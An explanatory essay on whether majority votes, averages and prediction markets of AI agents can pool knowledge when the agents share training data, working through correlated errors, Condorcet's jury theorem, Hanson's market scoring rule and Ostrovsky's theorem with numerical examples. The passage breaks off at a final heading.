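# Whether markets among AI agents can aggregate knowledge when the agents share training data

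## How opinions are pooled, and three ways they can be correlated

Information aggregation combines facts that different agents hold into one price, vote or estimate. Juries, polls of forecasters and financial markets all do it, and until recently people supplied the opinions. Now some opinions come from AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that can look things up, form an estimate and act on it. Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold, three online platforms for betting on events, support algorithmic traders (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*). Robinhood, a large American retail broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). A few companies make the underlying models and train them on much the same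 text, which is a reason to suspect that the agents will make the same mistakes.

Suppose someone asks ten AI agents for the probability that a regulator will approve a new drug by the end of June, and each answers 0.70. How much their agreement should count depends on the evidence behind the answers. Suppose every agent started at even odds and then found a different piece of evidence, 7/3 times as likely to turn up if approval is coming as if it is not. If the pieces are independent given the outcome, a person holding all ten would multiply the odds by 7/3 ten times and get roughly 4,800 to 1, a probability of 0.9998. If all ten agents instead read the same news article, the odds should move only once, to 7 to 3, and the probability should stay at 0.70 however many of the agents are asked. The ten answers are the same in both cases, so someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which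 case applies.

### Votes, averages and prices

A majority vote takes a yes or a no from each agent and goes with the larger side. Its best-known defence is a theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is right more often than wrong, and the votes are independent once the true state of the world is fixed, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) stresses the condition about the true state of the world. The theorem allows competent voters to agree because they all track the same truth, but it excludes any other common influence. The paper's example is a jury that sees more good in a defendant on sunny days. Even if an observer knows that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote is evidence about the weather, and therefore about how the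 next juror will vote.

An average combines one probability from each agent, with or without weights. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give two reasons why this helps. People have access to different signals about the future, and pooling those signals brings together information that no single person had. Their judgements are also noisy, and the noise partly cancels when their errors differ. A crowd can have either benefit without the other.

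In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a security that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, so its price can be read as a probability. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract on whether avian flu reaches the United States by a certain date. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies expects to profit by buying, and the buying pushes the price up.

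If the ten agents vote, all ten choose approval, and the result doesn't record their doubt. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.70 whether or not they share evidence, which is exactly right if they all read the same article and far too low if they hold ten separate pieces of evidence. A market could in principle reach the right figure in both cases, provided the traders can work out from the price what the others knew.

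The classic account of how a price could do this is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy runs on, because it exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in separate people's heads. In his example, a new use for tin has arisen somewhere, or a source of supply has failed. A few people know of it directly and change what they buy and sell. The price rises, and users of tin everywhere economise without learning which of the two things happened.

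Hayek was concerned with local knowledge, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty or an estate agent's knowledge of a passing opportunity. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might be in the best position to handle scientific knowledge. That concession applies fairly well to AI agents, because models trained on the same public text share a great deal of general knowledge, and a market adds little by pooling what every trader already knows. Local facts that the agents do not share could make such a market worthwhile. Hayek's argument does not depend on the traders' errors being independent.

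In economics, an agent's prior is the probability it assigns before it sees any evidence particular to the case, and a private signal is evidence that one agent has and the others do not. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, apply both terms to language models. Each model has its own prior, which may be wrong, and its private signal is whatever it receives beyond the question itself, such as the output of a tool or extra documents. They also observe that a model whose weights (the numbers that training sets) are fixed responds only to its input. Ten copies of one model given only the same question therefore have no private signals, and their answers can differ only through the randomness with which a model picks its words. Copies given different documents have private signals, but they still share a prior and process the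 documents in the same way. Models from different makers given only the same question have no private signals, but their priors may differ. Luo and colleagues experiment with the last two arrangements, both separately and combined.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

On an ordinary exchange a buyer has to wait for a seller. The economist Robin Hanson designed a way round this, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which Hanson (2007) sets out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. It is an automated market maker: a program that always quotes a price, trades with anyone, and moves the price by a fixed formula. If traders have so far bought $q_Y$ shares of Yes and $q_N$ shares of No, the price of Yes is

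$$p_Y = \frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}}$$

and the total that traders have paid in is tracked by a cost function,

$$C(q_Y, q_N) = b \ln\left(e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}\right).$$

A trader pays the cost after the purchase minus the cost before it. The larger $b$ is, the less a given purchase moves the price. Chen and Pennock remark that choosing $b$ is more art than science.

Suppose $b = 100$, the value used in the AI markets of Galanis and of Begin and colleagues. No one has traded yet, so the price of Yes is 0.50. A trader who believes the probability of approval is 0.70 must decide how far to push the price.

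| Trader stops at a price of | Shares bought | Cost | Profit if approved | Loss if not | Expected profit at a belief of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 51.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 5.4 |

The expected profit peaks where the price equals the trader's own belief. This trader expects a share of Yes to be worth 0.70 on average, and each small additional purchase costs the current price per share. Buying more therefore raises the expected profit until the price reaches 0.70 and lowers it after that.

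Hanson gives an equivalent description in which each trader replaces the last reported probability with a new one, pays the previous trader according to the old report, and receives a payment according to the new one. If the event happens, the trader's profit is $b \ln(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$; if it does not, the same expression applies with the probabilities of No. The trader controls only the new report, and the expected logarithmic payment is greatest when that report is honest. This is true for any previous report, however inaccurate and however much the earlier traders had in common, so the incentive to trade honestly does not depend on traders' errors being independent.

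It depends on the trader being indifferent to risk and caring only about the current round. Chen and Pennock point out that someone who can trade again may bluff by pushing the price in the wrong direction, hoping to profit later from others' mistakes.

A second limit matters more for what follows. If each trader moves the price to a personal belief, the final price is the belief of whoever traded last. A market pools information only because a sensible trader's belief already takes account of the price. In the drug example, the first agent moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70. A second agent, with a separate piece of evidence of the same strength, infers from the new price that somebody had good news, adds its own, and moves the price to about 0.84. If the second agent has instead read the same article as the first and knows it, it should leave the price at 0.70. If it doesn't know, it will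 still move the price to 0.84, and the market will have counted one article twice. Economists call a security separable if, under any common prior that allows it more than one value, no price can be every trader's own expectation. For such securities, as Galanis explains, theory predicts that rational traders end up pooling all their information. The theory assumes that these traders know who could have seen what.

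### Shared evidence, shared error and herding

Ten agents can go wrong together about the drug in three quite different ways.

The agents may share evidence, so that counting each agent's opinion counts the same evidence several times. Suppose each of the ten agents reads the same report of the drug's clinical trial, and reads it well. The report leaves out a liver problem that the regulator knows about. All ten agents say 0.70, as would an eleventh careful reader, but the regulator refuses approval.

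Dietrich and List (2004) work out this case for courtrooms in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their example, the jurors consider a hair that the wind blew to the crime scene from an innocent person's head. Each vote in the model is a noisy reading of the evidence, and the evidence is itself a noisy trace of the truth. Majority voting reduces the noise in the readings but not the noise in the evidence. To show that the votes are not independent in Condorcet's sense, Dietrich and List describe an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". The observer will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. If the votes were independent, the first ten would not affect that expectation.

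Shared error is a mistake that several agents make on the same question because they misread the evidence in the same way or share a bad starting point. This time the trial report is complete. It shows that the drug shrinks tumours, but the regulator wants proof that patients live longer, and all ten agents treat the first as proof of the second. A good reader of the same report would have said 0.40. The agents might also start with the same inflated idea of how often drugs win approval. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found something similar in practice, with three companies' models all leaning towards "Yes" on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

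An agent herds when it follows other agents' visible actions instead of its own signal. This can happen even when the agents have different documents and read them properly. For example, the first agent posts 0.70, and the next two post the same. The fourth has a memo that clearly points to rejection, but it also posts 0.70 because the others did, so the price never reflects the memo. Learning from a price is not herding in itself, and a market cannot work without it. It becomes harmful when an agent lets the price replace its own evidence, because later agents then see another opinion with no new fact behind it.

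Each case needs a different remedy. If the operator collects all ten answers before showing any of them, herding disappears, but the missing liver problem and the confusion about tumours remain. Different documents would help with the liver problem. Adding a hundred more copies of the same reader would not fix the confusion about tumours; only a reader that thinks differently would help.

The usual statistic, error correlation, measures how far two agents' errors move together across questions, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical up to scale. It does not separate these sources of correlation from one another or from other causes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on models that make rough numerical estimates and err on the same questions in the same direction. Similar training text would produce that pattern, but so would the way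 the questions were built or mistakes in the answer key. An audit indicated that the answer key was probably not the main cause, but similar training text and the way the questions were built both remain possible explanations.

### What training could contribute

Companies build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. Later, in preference tuning, it learns to produce the answers that raters prefer.

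Pretraining could plausibly produce both shared evidence and shared error. If an article is in every model's training text, all the agents have in effect read it, even when nobody gives it to them. If the article is wrong, they all start with the same error. The same text could also give them the same framings and the same sense of how often things happen, which affect how they read new documents. Shared evidence and shared error are hard to tell apart here, because after training nobody can easily say whether a model is recalling a false fact or reasoning badly from true ones.

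Preference tuning adds comparatively little evidence about the world, but it could push different agents towards the same favoured answer or the same overconfidence, which would be shared error. Begin and colleagues argue that pretraining gives models the same knowledge and that tuning then turns this into the same answers. In one family of models, they saw error correlation rise from 0.56 to 0.80 after tuning. Spiro lists overlapping training data, preference tuning and similar architecture as possible causes of common errors but does not try to separate them.

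Neither stage can produce herding alone, since an agent has to see what the others did before it can copy them. Tuning could conceivably make a model more likely to defer to opinions it is shown, but whoever runs the market decides whether to show them. The operator can also add shared evidence by giving every agent the same search tool, and therefore the same first page of results.

### The argument under test

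The case against pooling the opinions of AI models runs as follows.

1. Votes, averages and prices beat their individual members only when the members' errors are independent.
2. Common training makes the errors of AI agents dependent.
3. Trading in a market does not repair the dependence.
4. So agreement among AI models is weak evidence that they are right.

Begin and colleagues make nearly all of this argument. They start from the claim that prediction markets depend on participants' errors being independent. They find an error correlation of 0.70 among copies of one model and put the effective number of ten such agents (the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as precise) at about 1.4. Spiro applies the same reasoning to models from different companies and reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between three of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) draws a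 similar conclusion about AI oversight. It argues that when several models judge another model's output, they can share pretraining data, tuning procedures and blind spots, so their consensus looks stronger than it is.

Pooling opinions can help even when their errors are not independent. Atanasov and colleagues note that positive correlation between errors shrinks the benefit of averaging but does not eliminate it. Independence matters for cancelling noise, but a market can also combine facts that different traders hold, such as what a shipper knows and what an estate agent knows. Traders may gain from combining these facts even if they share many bad habits.

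The best supported step in the argument is that common training makes errors dependent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. But this kind of finding is stronger evidence that errors are dependent than it is of why, and what anyone could do about the dependence depends on its cause.

Whether a market corrects for correlated opinions depends on what the traders know. An agent that knows the others have the same evidence can leave the price alone, whereas a vote based on that evidence would count it again. An agent can't know about a blind spot it shares with the others, and no pricing formula will reveal it. The theory of information aggregation usually assumes that traders have a common prior, which lets each trader infer what another must have seen to buy at a given price. Agents with the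 same training might be unusually good at this inference, but none of them would notice if the prior were wrong.

Whether the evidence is "weak" depends on what it is compared with. The opinions of ten agents who read the same article are much weaker evidence than those of ten agents who found separate evidence. But they are still as informative as the opinion of one agent who read the article, which may be enough if the article is good.

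### Pooling what agents know and being right

An aggregate can contain everything the agents know and still be wrong. Dietrich and List distinguish the ideal vote, which a perfect reader of the available evidence would cast, from the correct vote, which matches the facts. For example, if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the ideal vote is "guilty" even though the correct vote is "not guilty".

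The same distinction applies to the drug example. When all ten agents have read the report that omits the liver problem, a price of 0.70 is a complete success as aggregation. The agents had nothing more to pool, and they were wrong because the report was wrong. Herding is a clear failure of aggregation, because the fourth agent had the memo and the price does not reflect it. It would still be a failure if the regulator approved the drug. Shared error is harder to classify. The price reflects all the documents, but a better reader would have priced them differently, and whether the agents "knew" that tumour shrinkage was not enough depends on what counts as knowing.

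A laboratory experiment can be designed so that a wrong price means the traders failed to pool their information. Galanis gives three AI traders a correct common prior and signals that together settle the answer, and counts information as aggregated when the final price is at or very near the true value of 0 or 1. On a real question about a drug, an election or a war, no one knows what forecast a perfect reading of all the agents' evidence would have produced, so a bad forecast from ten agreeing models may reflect bad pooling, misread evidence or a lack of evidence.

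## What correlated errors do to votes and averages

The case against pooling AI opinions is based on the premise that votes and averages are more accurate than their individual members only when the members' errors are independent. For an average, simple algebra shows how much correlation reduces the benefit of pooling.

### The error that averaging leaves behind

Suppose $N$ agents forecast the same quantity. Each forecast is the truth plus an error, and each agent's errors average out to zero over many questions. Every agent's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$ (its mean squared size), and every pair of agents has the same error correlation $\rho$, so each pair's covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the average is the sum of all $N$ variances and all $N(N-1)$ covariances, divided by $N^2$:

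$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}$$

The term $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/N$ shrinks as more agents join, but $\rho\sigma^2$ does not depend on $N$, so adding agents cannot reduce it. If a typical forecast misses by 10 percentage points, the average of ten independent forecasts misses by about 3.2. At a correlation of 0.70, the average of ten misses by about 8.5, and the average of a million by about 8.4.

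Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated how far averaging can reduce the variance in trades by seven language models across 64 made-up market scenarios. They first removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010.

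The effective number restates the same result as a head count. An average of $M$ independent forecasts has variance $\sigma^2/M$. Setting that equal to the variance above and solving for $M$ gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

which approaches $1/\rho$ as $N$ grows.

| Error correlation | 5 agents | 10 agents | 40 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
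| 0.40 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |

Two independent forecasters therefore beat any number of equally good ones whose errors correlate at 0.70. Someone with ten such agents gains almost nothing by adding thirty more, but quite a lot by finding ten whose errors correlate at 0.40.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied decision makers who consult several sources, mostly assuming normally distributed errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, with upper bounds that "tend to be remarkably low", and that the value of each further source can fall quickly. A 1991 note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, still called the result surprising in its subtitle. AI researchers now apply the same idea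 to panels of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), for example, finds that nine AI judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

### Bias that correlation does not measure

The algebra assumed that each agent's errors average out to zero. If every agent also forecasts too high by the same amount $\beta$ on every question, the mean squared error of the average becomes

$$\beta^2 + \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}$$

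and averaging leaves $\beta^2$ untouched. The error correlation gives no warning of this, because it measures how errors vary around their own means. Ten agents that all run eight points too high, with otherwise independent noise, have an error correlation of 0 and an effective number of 10. Their average is still about eight points too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) accordingly treats unbiasedness as the suspicious assumption behind the claim that the average of a large crowd's estimates converges on the truth.

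A constant bias is easy to correct. Anyone who has checked enough old forecasts against outcomes can subtract the eight points. If the lean towards "Yes" that Spiro found on forecasting questions is steady, the same method could remove some of it. The errors behind $\rho\sigma^2$ are harder to correct because they run high on one question and low on the next, so there is no fixed amount to subtract.

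### Condorcet's theorem and its dependent versions

Suppose an odd number $N$ of independent voters are each right with the same probability $p$. The chance of a correct majority, which by Condorcet's theorem rises towards 1 with $N$ if $p$ is above one half, is

$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly three are right in 30.9% of cases, exactly four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time. With eleven such voters it is right 92% of the time, and with many more it is almost always right.

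Correlation affects the share of correct votes just as it affects an average. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same effective number for votes, with $p(1-p)$ in place of $\sigma^2$. But the accuracy of a majority also depends on how often more than half the voters are wrong at once, which the pairwise correlation does not determine. Two panels whose members are each right 70% of the time can therefore have the same pairwise correlation but different majority accuracy.

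In one panel, every member reads the same file. The file is misleading in a quarter of cases, and each member has a 90% chance of reading it as a perfect reader would. A single member is right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The other panel answers a mixture of questions, 60% plain and 40% tricky. Each member is right 95% of the time on the plain questions and 32.5% of the time on the tricky ones.

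| | Independent votes | One shared file | Plain and tricky questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| One voter | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of five | 84% | 75% | 68% |
| Majority of very many | approaches 100% | approaches 75% | approaches 60% |

The panel with the tricky questions has the lower correlation but the worse vote. Its majority does worse than a single member because, when members are usually wrong on a question, their majority is wrong even more often. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula for estimating the accuracy of a vote from the effective number. For these two panels of five, the formula gives majority accuracies of about 70% and 72%, ranking the worse panel higher. So the effective number predicts the precision of an average well, but the accuracy of a vote fairly poorly.

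In a standard model of dependent votes, the accuracy of a three-member majority falls from $3p^2-2p^3$ to $p$, the accuracy of a single member, as the correlation goes from 0 to 1. In *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made live daily calls to buy or sell large American stocks, and all three calls were nearly always "buy". Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. A majority of three independent voters, each as accurate as one of these models, would have been right 64.9% of the time.

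Majority voting can tolerate some dependence between voters. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority still approaches certainty of being right if the average covariance between voters is small enough, as Pivato (2017) reports in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. Pivato extends this to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. A large country whose citizens influence only their friends and neighbours could meet this condition, because almost every pair of citizens are strangers. But if a crowd of AI agents is built on five underlying models, about one pair in five will share a model however many agents join, so the average covariance won't shrink towards zero.

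### When every voter has the same evidence

Dietrich and List reach a less hopeful result for jurors who all see the same evidence. They assume that jurors make independent mistakes in reading the evidence, and that each juror is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of matching the ideal reading approaches certainty, but its chance of matching the truth approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is the 75% ceiling for the panel with the shared file.

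The ceiling also limits what a unanimous vote can show. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely and five jurors all vote "guilty". If the votes are independent and each juror is right 70% of the time, the probability of guilt is about 99%. If the jurors share the file from the example, it is 75%, and it would still be 75% with five thousand jurors. Dietrich and List note that if a court requires 95% confidence, even ten million unanimous jurors may not be enough to convict. Sharing the file also makes unanimous errors much more common. Five independent jurors are all wrong in about one case in 400, while five who share the file are all wrong in about one in seven.

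Someone who sees votes on many questions can look for signs of correlated errors, because independent voters often disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time split with at least two on each side in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost never wrong. A panel that splits much less often than that probably has correlated errors, though easy questions or unequal accuracy can also reduce disagreement.

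Shared evidence is one example of a wider problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence. Votes become independent once everything the voters have in common is held fixed, including their evidence, their concepts and the temperature of the room. But some of these shared circumstances will be misleading, and in those the voters do worse than a coin flip. Even a large group's accuracy is therefore limited by how often the circumstances mislead.

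A cleverer rule for combining votes does not always help. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, suppose that each question has a difficulty common to all models and that each model adds a difficulty of its own. For models that are each right with probability $\alpha$, the error of the best possible rule, given endlessly many models, is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

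where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' total difficulties (a different number from the correlation between their right and wrong answers). For models that are right 70% of the time, the best attainable accuracy is 73% at $\rho = 0.70$, 80% at 0.40 and 95% at 0.10. The picture of a shared difficulty seems to fit real models reasonably well. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a similar one to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and it predicted the committees' losses on questions held back from the fitting.

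For copies of one model that answer from memory, common pretraining closely resembles a shared file, because the copies have no private signals. The jurors misread the file independently, but if the model tends to misread a certain kind of question, every copy tends to misread it too. A large vote then settles on the answer the model gives most often, which may not be the ideal reading. The panel with the tricky questions is therefore a better comparison than the jurors.

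Models from different companies are further from the jury case, since their training text only partly overlaps and they may interpret it differently. The ceiling also varies by subject, because training text is rarely misleading about the boiling point of water but may contain nothing useful about whether a drug will be approved next month.

Agents that can look things up may escape the ceiling. Dietrich and List contrast their courtroom with a case in which each juror sees the crime scene from a different angle and brings a separate item of evidence. Adding jurors then adds evidence, and Condorcet's result can hold. This condition is hard to meet because separate checks can share a source of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own virus test on one patient, whose physiology may distort all the tests. Similarly, agents that send similar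 queries to one search engine may all be misled by the same results.

### Whether pooling needs independence

The premise is false for averages. If the agents are equally accurate and their errors are less than perfectly correlated ($\rho < 1$), the variance of their average is below $\sigma^2$, so the average beats a single agent. Correlation does limit how much adding more agents can improve the average.

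Voting can also help when errors are correlated, although correlation can do real damage here, as the tricky questions showed. The shared-file panel gains five points from voting despite a correlation of 0.57. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a gain in practice from three classifiers that sort speakers at city council meetings. All three are built on the same AI model but receive their input in different forms. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. This is only one task, but it suggests that varying a model's input can make its errors somewhat less correlated, even when the model stays the same.

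A majority vote can do better when errors are negatively correlated than when they are independent. Suppose three voters are each right two times in three, and exactly one of them is wrong on every question. Their errors have a correlation of −0.5, and their majority is always right, whereas the majority of three independent voters with the same accuracy would be right 74% of the time. Such arrangements are rare because common influences usually push errors the same way. In a large group, any negative correlation must also be slight on average, because the average correlation among $N$ members cannot fall below $-1/(N-1)$.

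Accuracy can also matter more than independence. If five voters are each right 80% of the time and always vote alike, their majority is right 80% of the time. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach only 68%, and it takes seventeen of them to reach 80%. Adding two independent 60% voters to a single 80% voter lowers the group's accuracy to 74%. With averages, independence can matter more. The average of ten unbiased forecasters with independent errors is as accurate as the average of ten whose errors correlate at 0.70, even if each independent forecaster's error variance is 7.3 times as large.

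Turkmen and colleagues prove that combining the most accurate models is optimal if their errors are independent, but may not be if their errors are correlated. In one example, a mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% got a medical question right, while a group of mostly GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got it wrong. A single question proves little, but their method of choosing models for the information they add also beat choosing by accuracy on three datasets.

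Voters can even do better as a group by ignoring correlation. Levy and Razin (2015), in *Correlation neglect, voting behaviour and information aggregation*, model an election between a left-wing and a right-wing policy. All voters would want the policy that suits the true state of the world if they knew it, but they lean left or right with different strengths. Each receives two private signals, which are sometimes copies of each other. A voter who neglects correlation counts a copied signal twice, while a rational voter counts it once.

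If each signal is right 70% of the time, and leanings run from −1 to 1, one signal can overturn a leaning of up to 0.40, and two agreeing signals can overturn one of up to 0.69. When the two signals are copies, voters whose leanings fall between those strengths follow their leaning if they correctly count one signal, and follow the evidence if they count two. Double-counting is a mistake for the individual voter, but it puts more information into the result. It gains votes for the better policy in both states of the world as long as left-leaners make up between 30% and 70% of these in-between voters. In a more lopsided electorate, it gains votes for the better policy in the state where the electorate leans against that policy, which is where the extra votes are needed.

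The result doesn't carry over easily to AI forecasters. The correlation is between one voter's two sources, and the benefit exists only because voters were giving their evidence too little weight. Language models asked for a forecast have no policy to prefer, so they would need some other reason to give evidence too little weight, such as a strong default answer. Levy and Razin also note that when group members share their information before deciding, as in earlier work by Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein, neglecting correlation can make the group do worse than a single decision maker. Overconfidence from double-counted evidence also moves any average of probabilities, but it affects a vote only if it changes which side a voter picks.

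## What correlated signals do to a market price

Traders can sometimes adjust for correlation between their signals because each sees the price before acting, but a vote or a plain average has no way to do this.

### How a trader reads the price

Suppose two inspectors each examine one half of a factory, and a security pays 1 if either half has a fault. Each half has a 50% chance of a fault. The same crew maintains both halves, so nine times in ten they are either both faulty or both sound. The chance of at least one fault is 55%, so the price starts at 0.55.

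The first inspector finds no fault in her half. If she had found one, the security would have been certain to pay, and she would have bought until the price reached 1. Now it will pay only if the other half has a fault. The chance of that is 10%, so she sells until the price falls to 0.10. The second inspector sees the fall and concludes that her half is sound. But he has found a fault in his half, so he buys until the price reaches 1, which is correct. The correlation of 0.8 between the conditions of the two halves did no harm because both inspectors knew about it. If they had formed their estimates separately, the average of 0.10 and 1 would have been 0.55, the same as the estimate before either inspector looked.

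A later trader often doesn't need to know exactly what an earlier one saw. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) proves this for signals that are independent given the outcome. If the price is the earlier trader's honest probability, the later trader can convert it to odds and multiply those by the strength of its own evidence. The second agent in the drug example went from 0.70 to 0.84 this way.

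### Ostrovsky's theorem

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that a market can pool everything its traders know, however their signals are correlated, as long as the security is separable. To put the earlier definition exactly, let $X$ be the value of the security, which depends on the state of the world. The security is non-separable if there is some prior $P$ and some number $v$ such that

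$$E_P[X \mid \text{signal of trader } i] = v$$

for every trader $i$ and every signal that $P$ allows, even though $P$ gives some chance to a state in which $X$ is not $v$. A security is separable if no such prior exists.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires finitely many traders who care only about expected profit and share a prior from which the true state is drawn. Each trader plays a best response to the others' strategies, and they can trade for unlimited rounds before the market closes. Under these assumptions, the price of a separable security converges to its expected value given all the traders' signals, even if they bluff along the way. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) gives a matching result for traders who instead always move the price to their current belief.

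Ostrovsky explains the proof through an onlooker who knows the traders' strategies and sees every price. The onlooker's beliefs eventually settle. If they settle while the value is still uncertain, separability guarantees that some trader can expect a profit from moving the price, and that this profit does not shrink towards zero as trading continues. A trader who never takes such a profit is not playing a best response, which contradicts the assumptions.

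Many ordinary securities are separable, including any that pays 1 in exactly one state and any whose value rises with the sum of the traders' signals. The factory security is also separable, because its value is the higher of the two inspectors' findings, counting a fault as 1 and a sound half as 0.

So trading can correct for dependence that comes from shared evidence if the traders know how their evidence overlaps. This is a demanding condition for real traders, and the AI traders that Galanis studied fell short of the theorem's prediction in the harder tasks. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) also show that trading a separable security can fail to pool information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that kind of uncertainty. In *Aggregation and design of information in asset markets with adverse selection*, Asriyan, Fuchs and Green study a decentralised market in which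 each seller's behaviour is a separate clue to a common hidden state. They find that even a very large number of informed traders need not reveal the state.

### How a price gets stuck

A market can fail to pool information even when the traders' signals are independent and they have no training in common. Suppose two traders each toss a fair coin and see only their own result, and a security pays 1 if the results differ. Whichever result a trader sees, the other is equally likely to have seen the same or the opposite, so both value the security at 0.50. The price stays there and neither learns anything, even though together they know whether the security pays. Ostrovsky takes this example from work by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis.

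The deadlock depends on the coins being exactly fair. If the first trader's coin lands heads 60% of the time, the second trader values the security at 0.60 after seeing tails and at 0.40 after seeing heads. An honest trade then reveals what the second trader saw, and the first trader can move the price to 0 or 1. Ostrovsky leaves open whether strategic traders would always move the price to 0 or 1.

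Agents that don't know what the others have read can get stuck in the same way. Suppose there are two articles about the drug, and each of two agents picks one at random. Each article has a 70% chance of being favourable if the drug will be approved and a 30% chance if it won't. If both agents find good news, the probability of approval should be 0.70 if they read the same article and 0.84 if they read different ones. From the price, each agent can tell that the other had good news, but not which article it came from. Allowing for an even chance of overlap, both settle on 0.75. They could work out whether the right figure is 0.70 or 0.84 by comparing titles, but neither can learn anything about the overlap from its own title alone.

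Here too, a slight asymmetry would help in theory. If 60% of agents pick the first article, its readers should suspect more overlap with other agents than readers of the second article do. A second agent would then move the price to 0.74 if it had read the first article and to 0.77 if it had read the other. The first agent could tell from the price which article the second agent had read, but a little noise would hide the difference. It would be much easier for the operator to ask the agents what they had read.

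### When every trader makes the same mistake

Ostrovsky's theorem assumes the common prior is correct. If all traders hold the same wrong prior, or misread evidence in the same way, the price converges to the value their pooled evidence would imply if that prior or reading were correct.

Suppose ten agents each read a different enthusiastic press release about the drug. They all believe that enthusiasm is 7/3 times as likely if the drug will be approved as if it won't. Companies actually sound equally enthusiastic either way, so the press releases are uninformative and the probability should stay at 0.50. If each agent gave its opinion separately, the average would be 0.70. In a market, each agent would infer good news from the price and add its own, pushing the price to 0.9998. The agents would have pooled their signals exactly as the theorem predicts, but the market price would be much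 further from 0.50 than the average of their separate opinions.

Starting from the wrong odds does less damage than misreading the evidence. If the agents start at odds of 7 to 3 instead of even odds, their final odds are too high by a factor of 7/3, however many pieces of evidence they pool. If they misread the evidence, each piece adds a new error. A wrong prior over the signals does no lasting harm if the pooled signals settle the question beyond doubt and the prior gives the truth a nonzero probability.

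None of the ten agents expects to profit by correcting the price, because each thinks 0.9998 is right. A trader who saw that the press releases were worthless would value No shares at 0.50 each and could buy them for 0.0002.

### Agents that agree have little reason to trade

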